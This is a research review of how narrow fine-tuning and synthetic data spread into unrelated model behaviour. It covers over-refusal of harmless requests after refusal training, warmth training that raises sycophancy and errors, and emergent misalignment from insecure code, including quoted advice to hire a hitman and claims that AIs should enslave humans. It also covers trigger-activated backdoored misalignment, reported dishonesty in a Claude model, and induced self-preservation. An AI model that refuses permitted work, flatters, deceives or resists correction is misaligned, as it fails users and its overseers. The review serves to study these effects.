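A model can learn a rule from synthetic training data alone. In *Rule-adhering synthetic data*, Platzer and Krchova (2022) trained a generator on 2,000 records from the Adult dataset to produce 100,000 artificial ones. They enforced four rules about which values can occur together, either in the generator's loss, while drawing the records, or both. For example, a husband or wife must be married, and a person with a doctorate must be at least 25. A separate classifier then learned to predict income from the artificial records, so the rules reached it only through the data.

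Enforcing the rules didn't change the classifier's AUC. Platzer and Krchova, who work for a company that sells synthetic data, didn't measure importance rankings. A large change in the rankings would be surprising, because fewer than 2% of the records broke a rule even when the generator had no information about the rules. The rules also didn't specify how the columns determine income. A rule that changes which people count as high earners could have a much larger effect. The generated datasets are public, so anyone could compute SHAP values for classifiers trained on data generated with and without the rules.

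Giles, Hosseini and colleagues did compare importance rankings, using synthetic data designed to protect privacy. In *Faking feature importance* (2022), they trained random forests on original and synthetic tables and ranked the columns by SHAP value. They compared two rankings, $S$ and $T$, with rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO} = \sum_{d=1}^{k}(1-p)p^{d-1}\,\frac{|S_{1:d}\cap T_{1:d}|}{d}.$$

The fraction is the share of columns that the two top-$d$ lists have in common. The factor $p$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to longer lists, so changes near the top of the ranking matter most.

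The parameter $\epsilon$ sets the level of privacy, and smaller values give stronger protection. When $\epsilon$ was below 0.4, the generator PrivBayes preserved the rankings poorly on all three real datasets. It did no better than simple baselines, one of which destroyed all relationships between columns by resampling each one independently. Even with weak privacy, the rankings were only about as close to the original as those from a random 1% to 10% of the real records.

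The size of the shift also depended on the table. In an artificial dataset with three clearly different levels of importance, the columns kept their ranking at every privacy level. When columns had nearly equal importance, their order changed between runs even on the original data, so a change in rank can exaggerate a small change in reliance. In a dataset on household poverty, columns that summarised a whole household, such as its members' schooling, were important in the original data but not in the data generated by PrivBayes, which had effectively treated each person as a separate household. This loss remained at every privacy level, so adding less noise wouldn't fix it.

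The synthetic data affected predictions less than importance rankings. Forests trained on it usually still predicted better than forests trained on independently resampled columns. These results are evidence that changing the training data can shift importance, but Giles and colleagues changed the data to protect privacy, not to teach a rule. Because the generator itself can change the rankings, generated examples that teach a rule should be compared with control data from the same generator.

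### Tabular foundation models

Developers usually pretrain a tabular foundation model on a very large number of artificial tables. The model can then predict labels in a new table from a set of labelled rows, without changing its weights. Data that teaches a rule could enter through the pretraining tables, through fine-tuning, or through the labelled rows. The pension data could test the effect of the labelled rows, since one such model, TabPFNv2, handles tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Researchers could give it type A claims and then type B claims, and any change in reliance would come from the rows alone.

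Research on the pretraining tables has focused on performance. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (Zhao, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared the artificial tables used to pretrain four models with real benchmark datasets on 21 statistical properties. Models tended to predict better when their artificial tables more closely resembled the benchmarks. But this link mostly disappeared once the researchers removed each model's average resemblance, so differences in the models' design or training could explain it. They did not examine how the pretraining tables relate to which columns a model uses.

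Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN-Wide*, continued TabPFNv2's pretraining on artificial tables with up to 8,000 columns, many of them noisy mixtures of other columns. The resulting model was more robust to noise, which could mean that it relied less on irrelevant columns. Kolberg and colleagues measured each column's importance by attention, the weights that determine how strongly the network combines information from different parts of its input. On biomedical data, many of the highest-scoring columns matched earlier biological findings, which supports using the scores as a rough guide to what the new model relies on. Measuring a shift in that reliance would also require the original model's scores on the same tables, and preferably a second measure of importance, since attention can be high for irrelevant inputs.

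Fine-tuning can change the predictions of tabular foundation models a great deal. Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models*, tested six models on three collections of datasets. On the largest collection, full fine-tuning lowered TabICL's average accuracy from 84.7% to 76.7%, but TabPFN's only from 85.1% to 84.6%. They measured accuracy, calibration and fairness, but not which columns the models relied on, so TabICL's drop could come from relying on the wrong columns or from using the right ones badly.

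## What else changes when a language model is taught to refuse or to adopt a tone?

Teaching a language model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it refuse some harmless ones too. Teaching it to sound warm can make it less accurate, though researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from the warmth itself. Refusal policies and required tones are the closest equivalents in language models to the single pension-age rule. Most studies of their side effects measure how often a model behaves in a certain way, not which features it relies on.

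### How refusals spread to harmless requests

The usual training set pairs harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. Fine-tuning lowers the average, over all these examples, of

$$-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the desired answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives that token. Refusals can be a small part of the data. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The three models they trained then responded safely to between 72% and 95% of harmful test requests.

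The same models also refused many harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how to kill a Python process. On OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 such requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 28%, Qwen2.5-7B refused 66% and Llama-3-8B refused 41%. Lu and colleagues don't give exact refusal rates from before the training, but Qwen2.5-1.5B answered most of these requests then.

Their explanation is that the model treats the two kinds of request as similar. A training step that makes the model more likely to refuse a request $x$ also affects another request $x'$, roughly in proportion to the size of

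$$K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top},$$

where $z$ holds the model's scores for the first token of its answer. $K$ is large when the weight changes that affect one answer also affect the other. In samples of 25 requests of each kind, it stayed high between harmful requests and their look-alikes throughout training.

To test whether models refuse harmless requests because the activations for them resemble those for harmful ones, Lu and colleagues added a stage before refusal training that pushes the two sets of activations apart. Qwen2.5-7B then refused 29% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench instead of 66%, while its rate of safe responses fell only from 95% to 94%. The extra stage used 250 harmless requests that look harmful, so training on these examples could explain some of the drop in refusals. But adding such examples to ordinary refusal training lowered the rate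 only to 47%, so the similarity in activations probably matters too.

Models may refuse some harmless queries partly because of their wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes harmful training requests, removes the openly harmful words, and calls what remains "refusal triggers". In the models' internal states, the harmless queries they refused were closer to these triggers than the harmless queries they answered. A model could therefore learn to refuse in response to a phrase like "give me detailed steps for", because the phrase often accompanies a refusal in training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) looks at the refusal instead, separating the statement that the model won't help from the reason it gives. It finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals.

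Training a model to refuse requests on one subject can also change how it responds to unrelated requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. They trained it on about 40,000 harmful political requests, each paired with a refusal. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but it also rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a test with 250 safe requests, most of them unrelated to politics. The training also had a welcome side effect, as unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%.

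Here the model learned the rule too broadly. Every example ended in a refusal, so refusing everything fitted the data as well as the intended policy did. In another comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added pairs of political requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless request fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful one fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The training sets in these comparisons differ in more than one way, and each result comes from a single seed, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

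### Tracing a change in refusals to single training examples

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied how each training example changes the link between internal concepts and refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To choose a layer, they computed the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then tried removing and adding that direction. At layer 10, removing it stopped the model from refusing any of 16 harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse 15 of 16 harmless ones.

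They then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer, which split the activations into 12,288 components. They kept the 75 whose average strength differed most clearly between harmful and harmless requests. A simple linear model predicts refusal from these components:

$$W = U^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I.$$

Each row of $X$ records how strongly the 75 components fire on one request, and $Y$ contains the log-probability that the model answers "I can't". The weights $W$ link each component to refusal, and $\lambda$ keeps them small.

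This model predicts refusals only roughly. On held-out requests, half of which the language model had refused, its accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 68% for always predicting that the language model would answer.

The training examples were 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmless requests with helpful answers. For each one, Habibi and colleagues took a single training step from the original model and measured two changes: how strongly the components fired ($\Delta X$) and how likely "I can't" became ($\Delta Y$). The resulting change in the weights is approximately

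$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\big[X^\top(\Delta Y - \Delta X\,W) + \Delta X^\top(Y - XW)\big],$$

where $XW$ is the linear model's prediction before the step.

One component fires on requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, though also on some unrelated text. Its weight began at −3.14, which predicts compliance. All 200 training examples moved this weight towards refusal, although most had nothing to do with such groups. Harmful and harmless examples changed the component's strength by about the same amount, but the harmful ones raised the probability of refusal more. The example with the largest effect was "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English", paired with a refusal.

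This could be a useful correction, since the original model refused less often when the component fired strongly. But the shift might have little to do with religion or ethnicity, because the linear model has no constant term, its inputs can't be negative, and it has to produce log-probabilities of around −28. Suppose a component fires with strength 1 on every request, and training raises the log-probability of "I can't" from −28 to −27 on all of them. Ignoring the penalty, the weight also rises from −28 to −27, which looks like a stronger link to refusal even though the component doesn't distinguish one request from another.

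A general increase in the model's tendency to say "I can't" could therefore explain much of the shift, at least for the harmful examples, whose answers all began with "I can't provide this." Habibi and colleagues report that 71 of the 75 components shifted in a consistent direction across all 200 examples, so the pattern isn't unique to this component. Refitting the linear model with a constant term would show how much of the shift remains.

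Single examples also affected components that seemed unrelated to them. An example of refusing to "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as one would expect, but also the link between refusal and religious and ethnic groups. Among the ten components it affected most unusually, the one for trivia and everyday productivity questions had the largest change in weight.

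The ranking of training examples by influence was fairly stable across two sets of harmful requests, one of 5,326 and one of 3,986. The rank correlation was 0.862, and 40 of the 50 most influential examples were the same for both sets. However, many requests appeared in both sets, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is stable. In smaller sets of 2,000 requests, whether harmful or harmless examples had the higher influence varied with the sample.

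When Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all 200 examples, its refusals of harmful test requests rose from 74 to 97 out of 100. Their accuracy figures imply that refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 4 to 38 out of 100, even though half the training examples showed the model helping. Removing 34 examples of refusing harmful requests, chosen because their effects fell on the wrong components, lowered refusals of harmless requests to 28, while the model still refused 96 harmful ones. But the removal left 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers in the training data, and the researchers did not test removing 34 refusals at random, so the improvement could come from the new balance rather than the choice of examples.

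### Removing refusals in one domain

Training a model to stop refusing requests in one domain can also make it refuse less in others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained two models to stop refusing requests about either cybersecurity or safety. They collected each model's own refusals in one domain and trained it to make them less likely. Unlike training on insecure code, this method doesn't show the model any harmful answers. The table gives refusal rates from the study's 2025 version, *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, rounded to whole percentages.

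| Test | Mistral-7B, original | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Qwen-7B, original | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 93% | 10% | 13% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 98% | 91% | 18% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% | 100% | 95% | 62% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Medical and legal | 46% | 40% | 17% | 42% | 42% | 33% |
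| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% | 32% | 32% | 25% |
| Sensitive content | 23% | 24% | 17% | 35% | 25% | 7% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 42% | 45% | 35% | 52% | 47% | 11% |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had fairly narrow effects, apart from a 30-point drop in Mistral's safety refusals. Removing safety refusals affected almost everything except general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by about one point at most in either case.

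Part of this spread may reflect how broad the "safety" domain is. Its training requests came from four general collections of harmful requests, so cybersecurity refusals could have dropped because the cybersecurity requests were similar to those used in training. The drop on bias is harder to explain this way, because that test consists of questions about religious stereotypes. Fewer refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are an improvement, and they fit the idea that training lowered a general tendency to refuse.

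That tendency can be at least partly separated by domain. When Mushtaq and colleagues added refusal examples from the other domains to the safety training, Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity returned to 70%, slightly above the original rate, but its rate on bias recovered only to 57%.

### What warmth training did to accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to sound warmer changes how accurate its answers are. They used five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten conversations for two passes through the data.

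The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average effect was 7.43 points, below the 10 to 30 points in the article's abstract. The effect grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as thinking that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

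Several checks are evidence against a general loss of ability. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests at rates similar to the originals'. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. In the most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

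When a model agrees with a user's false belief, it could be applying warmth too broadly. Ibrahim and colleagues count validating language as part of warmth, and a model might extend validation from people's feelings to their claims. But wrong answers to plain trivia questions are a change outside the rule, because those questions contain no feeling or opinion to validate and the rewriting instructions explicitly required the facts to stay the same.

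Warmth training may weaken refusals more than the harmful-request test suggests. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models more susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Both results could be right if the weakness appears only with jailbreaks.

### Is warmth to blame, or the fine-tuning data?

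Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the fine-tuning conversations caused most of the damage. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained one copy of each model on the original answers and another on warm rewrites of them. The table shows the change in score from the original model, in percentage points.

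| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, no tone change | Llama-3.1-8B, warm | Qwen3-8B, no tone change | Qwen3-8B, warm | DeepSeek-R1, no tone change | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Common falsehoods | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Medical questions | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

The warm copy did worse than its control in only four of the twelve comparisons, by at most 4 points. Anyone who simply compared these models before and after training would have blamed warmth for losses that the conversations caused anyway.

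This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because the cold-style models also trained on the same conversations and mostly kept their accuracy. One possible reason is that Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on larger models (Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o), and smaller models may lose more from any fine-tuning. Another is that GPT-4o rewrote the cold answers, while Shi and colleagues' control used ChatGPT's original answers, which may have been worse.

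Shi and colleagues' own data also contains some evidence against warmth. They trained additional copies of the models on answers whose tone depended on the task, for example firm when the user was wrong and warm when the user needed emotional support. On the test of honesty under pressure, the uniformly warm copies scored 3 to 29 points lower than the task-dependent ones. This held for all three models, with both the original conversations and a second dataset closer to the tests. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance, but the difference was in the same direction in all six comparisons.

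The sycophancy test can't show whether warmth makes models agree with users more, because the original Llama model gave a non-sycophantic answer only 3.7% of the time and so had almost no room to get worse. A better test would be to train the larger models on the original, cold and warm versions of the same conversations, then ask each model factual questions with and without a false belief stated by the user.

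## How far does narrow fine-tuning spread into unrelated behaviour?

Narrow fine-tuning can change how a language model answers questions on subjects absent from the training data. Most of the evidence comes from data built to demonstrate a task or a style, not to teach a rule, so it applies to rule-teaching data by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, since developers also usually teach refusal policies and required tones through demonstrations.

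### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security vulnerability and no comment or explanation. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored the answers for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. These answers included a suggestion to hire a hitman, given to a user fed up with their husband, and a claim that AIs should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a more capable model, and close to zero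 for weaker models. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

Several controls narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same kind of request didn't become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but didn't show the same broad misalignment.

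The control that changes only the request's stated purpose matters most for rule-teaching data, because the answers stay the same. A developer therefore can't judge how far the effects of a set of demonstrations will spread by reading the answers alone. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns the intent the answers imply, which is one of several competing explanations.

Another experiment added a trigger, such as a specific word in the user's message. The resulting models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a before-and-after test without it would have shown no shift.

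### Inconsistent effects

The fine-tuned models give misaligned answers only some of the time. Even GPT-4.1 gave acceptable answers about half the time, and models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more often when asked to respond in JSON or as Python strings, which look more like code. The Python format raised the rate for every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

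Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern after fine-tuning models on 14,927 number sequences. GPT-4o had generated the sequences under an instruction to be evil, which the researchers removed from the training data. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned models gave the most misaligned answers when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts, so testing only in ordinary conversation could miss much of the misalignment.

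The effect also varies between training runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt in which Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly the largest. This fits the higher rates in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but it also makes a single run weak evidence about a small model.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the choice of questions, judge and cut-off scores. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single rate with separate rates for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Its benchmark has 3,202 test items. It leaves out items on the subject of the training data, so a model trained on insecure code isn't asked for malware. The paper also compares most of the fine-tuned models with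 controls trained on the same prompts but with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight open-weight models once on each of 13 datasets. Some of the fine-tuned models had nearly the same overall rate on the original eight questions but very different profiles across the eight behaviours. Chance could account for some of these differences, since there was only one training run for each model and dataset, but two models with a 20% rate may still need quite different corrections.

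### Harmless-looking data

Training data can have broad effects without being harmful. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers in dry academic prose, using right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions of the answers. The right-leaning version moved the model's answers to the right on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning version moved them to the left. Answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing barely changed, and accuracy on a mathematics test stayed within one point of the original model's.

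They also asked the model open-ended questions about what it thought of various groups of people. The table shows how often the answers contained extreme content.

| Fine-tuning data | Training examples | Extreme answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 28% |
| Musical taste of a conservative country-music fan | 100 | 51% |
| Pseudoscientific food-safety advice | 100 | 69% |

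The food-safety advice is factually wrong, so only the economics and music data count as harmless-looking.

The right-leaning economics model probably also became more willing to go along with leading questions, so not all of the change looks like a new political identity. Its extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that push for extreme right-wing views, and by about as much, from 0.11 to 0.31, on prompts that push for extreme left-wing views. The model trained on balanced answers also ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of the right-leaning content.

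Two of the datasets resemble data for teaching a model a required tone. One had 100 accurate food-safety answers written in the style of a wellness magazine, and the other had 50 pieces of supplement marketing whose claims all had research support. The original model scored 0.74 for pushing back when users expressed dangerous delusions. The score fell to 0.58 after the wellness-style training and 0.59 after the marketing training. Because both comparisons are with the original model, the drops could reflect the subject matter as well as the tone.

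Graham and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training a model on outdated bird names unexpectedly changed the identity it seemed to adopt.

### Incidental patterns in ordinary training data

The training data for a commercial assistant combines many datasets, each meant to teach a different behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also learn accidental patterns from these mixtures. They studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its training data.

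One of its datasets clearly teaches a rule, with about 11,000 prompts that train the model to push back against users and reject false premises. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject true attributions in the same format too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

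To confirm the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models on different mixtures. The models made fewer wrong rejections when the mixture had fewer false-invention questions or added questions about true inventions with proper answers. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts also helped, so the general lesson about pushing back had contributed. All of these models still rejected more than 90% of false attributions, so in this case the developers could have avoided much of the damage without giving up the rule.

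Other patterns in the data had nothing to do with what the developers wanted to teach:

| Pattern in the training data | Tülu 3's behaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|
| "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | It writes unrequested code in reply to very formal language |
| 220 prompts teach the model that the research institute Ai2 made it | It sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models |
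| In one mathematics dataset, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX (code for typesetting formulas) and 65% of answers use a Python algebra tool | Adding LaTeX to a question makes it use the tool 50% more often, although it has no access to the tool and can invent the results |
| Data-extraction tasks have a fixed layout and often ask for one-word answers | Reasoning questions in that layout get answers 70% shorter, and accuracy drops by 14% |

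The evidence for these four is that the behaviour closely matches the data. The researchers used retraining to establish the cause only for the invention questions and for a stock phrase that Tülu 3 adds to some mathematics answers.

Similar failures also appeared in commercial models from late 2025. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. An automated search found prompts that triggered unwarranted contradictions 52% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 9% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the search kept the prompts that caused the worst failures. The training data for these models isn't public, so the link to accidental patterns in that data is an inference.

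### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8.

The removal made Opus 4.8 fall for scams more easily and negotiate worse deals in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Starting from $500, it finished with $2,992 at its maximum effort setting and $5,787 at the high setting, compared with $10,937 and $7,971 for Opus 4.7. The outside testers, Andon Labs, found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the concerning behaviour they had seen in other recent models.

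Anthropic doesn't report rates of dishonesty with and without the training, and the two models differ in other ways, so neither the harm nor the drawback can be measured precisely. It is also unclear how far the dishonesty spread. The system card discusses it in the context of a business simulation, where deceiving a supplier could be part of what the model learned about making money. That would mean the model had overlearned how to make money, which is a different problem from dishonesty in an unrelated area such as medical advice.

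### The same behaviour in other subjects

Single cases can't show whether the spread follows any regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for one by training five models many times with different settings. The data contained either unsafe advice or excessive flattery, always on a single subject such as medicine. They then measured how often each model showed the behaviour in that subject ($p_{\text{in}}$) and in another one ($p_{\text{out}}$). For a given pair of subjects, the results fell close to the line

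$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into the matching point on a normal curve. A smaller slope $\beta$ means that the behaviour rises more slowly in the other subject. Take $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$ as an invented example. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the home-repair rate would rise to 61%.

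Different models usually shared the same line. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. When Mukherjee and colleagues used the line from four models to predict the fifth, the median $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. Flattery also spread further, appearing about as often in the untrained subjects as in the trained one.

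### The spillover matrix

Fine-tuning could also change a model in ways that don't resemble the training data at all. To look for such changes, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) induced 24 traits one at a time and measured the effect of each on all the others. The traits, or propensities, range from sycophancy and power-seeking to cooperation and concern for animals.

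The study used four methods. Two leave the model's weights unchanged: a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and eight examples of the trait in the prompt. The other two change the weights through fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations or reinforcement learning that rewards answers showing the trait. The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before the training that makes it an assistant) and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The study applied all four methods only to Qwen3.5-9B.

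Each trait has at least 100 test questions, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers convert a score $s$ to log-odds, which keeps differences near the ends of the scale from looking too small:

$$\ell = \log\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{s+0.5}{101}.$$

The spillover from trait $A$ to trait $B$ is the change in the average log-odds for $B$, divided by the standard deviation of $B$'s log-odds across prompts:

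$$S(A \to B) = \frac{\bar\ell_B(\text{after inducing } A) - \bar\ell_B(\text{before})}{\sigma_B}.$$

These values fill a table with the induced trait in the rows and the measured trait in the columns, like the six-by-six table proposed for the pension conditions. The 552 off-diagonal cells show the spillover. The researchers excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the induced trait had moved by less than 0.2.

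The other traits typically changed, on average, about a quarter as much as the induced trait, and they changed more when the induced trait did. Inducing some harmless-sounding traits raised worrying ones in all three models. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62.

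Part of this spillover has little to do with the trait in the training data. In Qwen3.5-9B, compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.56 on average when the researchers fine-tuned for other traits, and by 0.15 when they fine-tuned on neutral datasets that targeted no trait. The average includes traits such as spitefulness, which could themselves raise compliance, so the effect of fine-tuning as such probably lies between the two figures. Hunter and colleagues call the average change across traits "drift". In Qwen3.5-9B, it pointed strongly towards the base version, as if fine-tuning on almost anything partly undid the training that made the model an assistant.

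### Which predictions worked

The researchers compared several ways to predict the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the results, where 1 would mean the method ranked every cell correctly.

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other two models for the same trait | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait in the same model | 0.58 |
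| Drift, ignoring which trait the data taught | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| The best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Training on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | about 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from $B$ to $A$ | 0.18 |

Drift predicted as well as the system prompt did, even though it contains no information about the trait being taught. Much of what is predictable is therefore a tendency of the model, and the part that depends on the lesson is harder to predict. Calculating drift requires many earlier fine-tuning runs on the same model, so it takes much more compute than a system prompt, which requires no training.

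The side effects of teaching a model a trait depend heavily on the method. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait in the same model had only moderately similar side effects, with a correlation of 0.42. The effects of examples in the prompt predicted those of fine-tuning well in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B (0.67) but poorly in the assistant version (0.16). The reverse effect predicted fine-tuning poorly but reinforcement learning fairly well (0.56). A developer who checks a rule with a prompt and then trains the model on it should expect some different side effects.

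Human psychology also didn't reliably predict how fine-tuning would change individual traits. Fine-tuning for cooperation lowered both agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52, even though cooperative people tend to be kind.

Each run used one seed, so individual cells are less certain than the overall correlations. The demonstrations also carried traits besides the intended one, partly because another model wrote most of them. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers that three other models had written without being told to show any trait. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, the changes in Llama's traits had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences between the two models. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38, no better than chance, for Nemotron. When developers use a model to write examples that teach a rule, the examples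 may also teach some of that model's other habits.

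## What changes inside a language model after narrow fine-tuning?

Asking a fine-tuned model questions uncovers only the changes that someone thought to look for. Comparing its activations with the original model's takes less guesswork, and after narrow fine-tuning the comparison often reveals the subject of the training data, even when the models process unrelated text. Researchers have to alter the activations to find out whether such a change affects the model's answers.

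### Activation differences

To compute an activation difference, a researcher runs the same text through both models, takes the activations at the same layer and token, and subtracts. Averaged over $N$ passages, the difference at the $j$-th token is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{orig}}(x_n)\big].$$

The averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular passage. What remains is whatever fine-tuning adds to the activations regardless of the text.

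*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) computed this average difference for the first five tokens of 10,000 web passages, at each model's middle layer, and translated it into words with two tools. The logit lens feeds the difference to the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for each possible next token. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that repeats words in pairs, so that the model continues the pattern by naming what the difference represents.

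They tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six had learned to play a guessing game in which they keep a word secret. The last had learned to express a love of cats after training on number sequences. At the most informative token, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the training data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the relevant words included "stocks" and "investments".

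Minder and colleagues also steered the fine-tuned models, which means adding a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes. On 20 unrelated prompts, the steered models' answers closely resembled the training data. In response to a prompt for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote "a cozy cat coffee".

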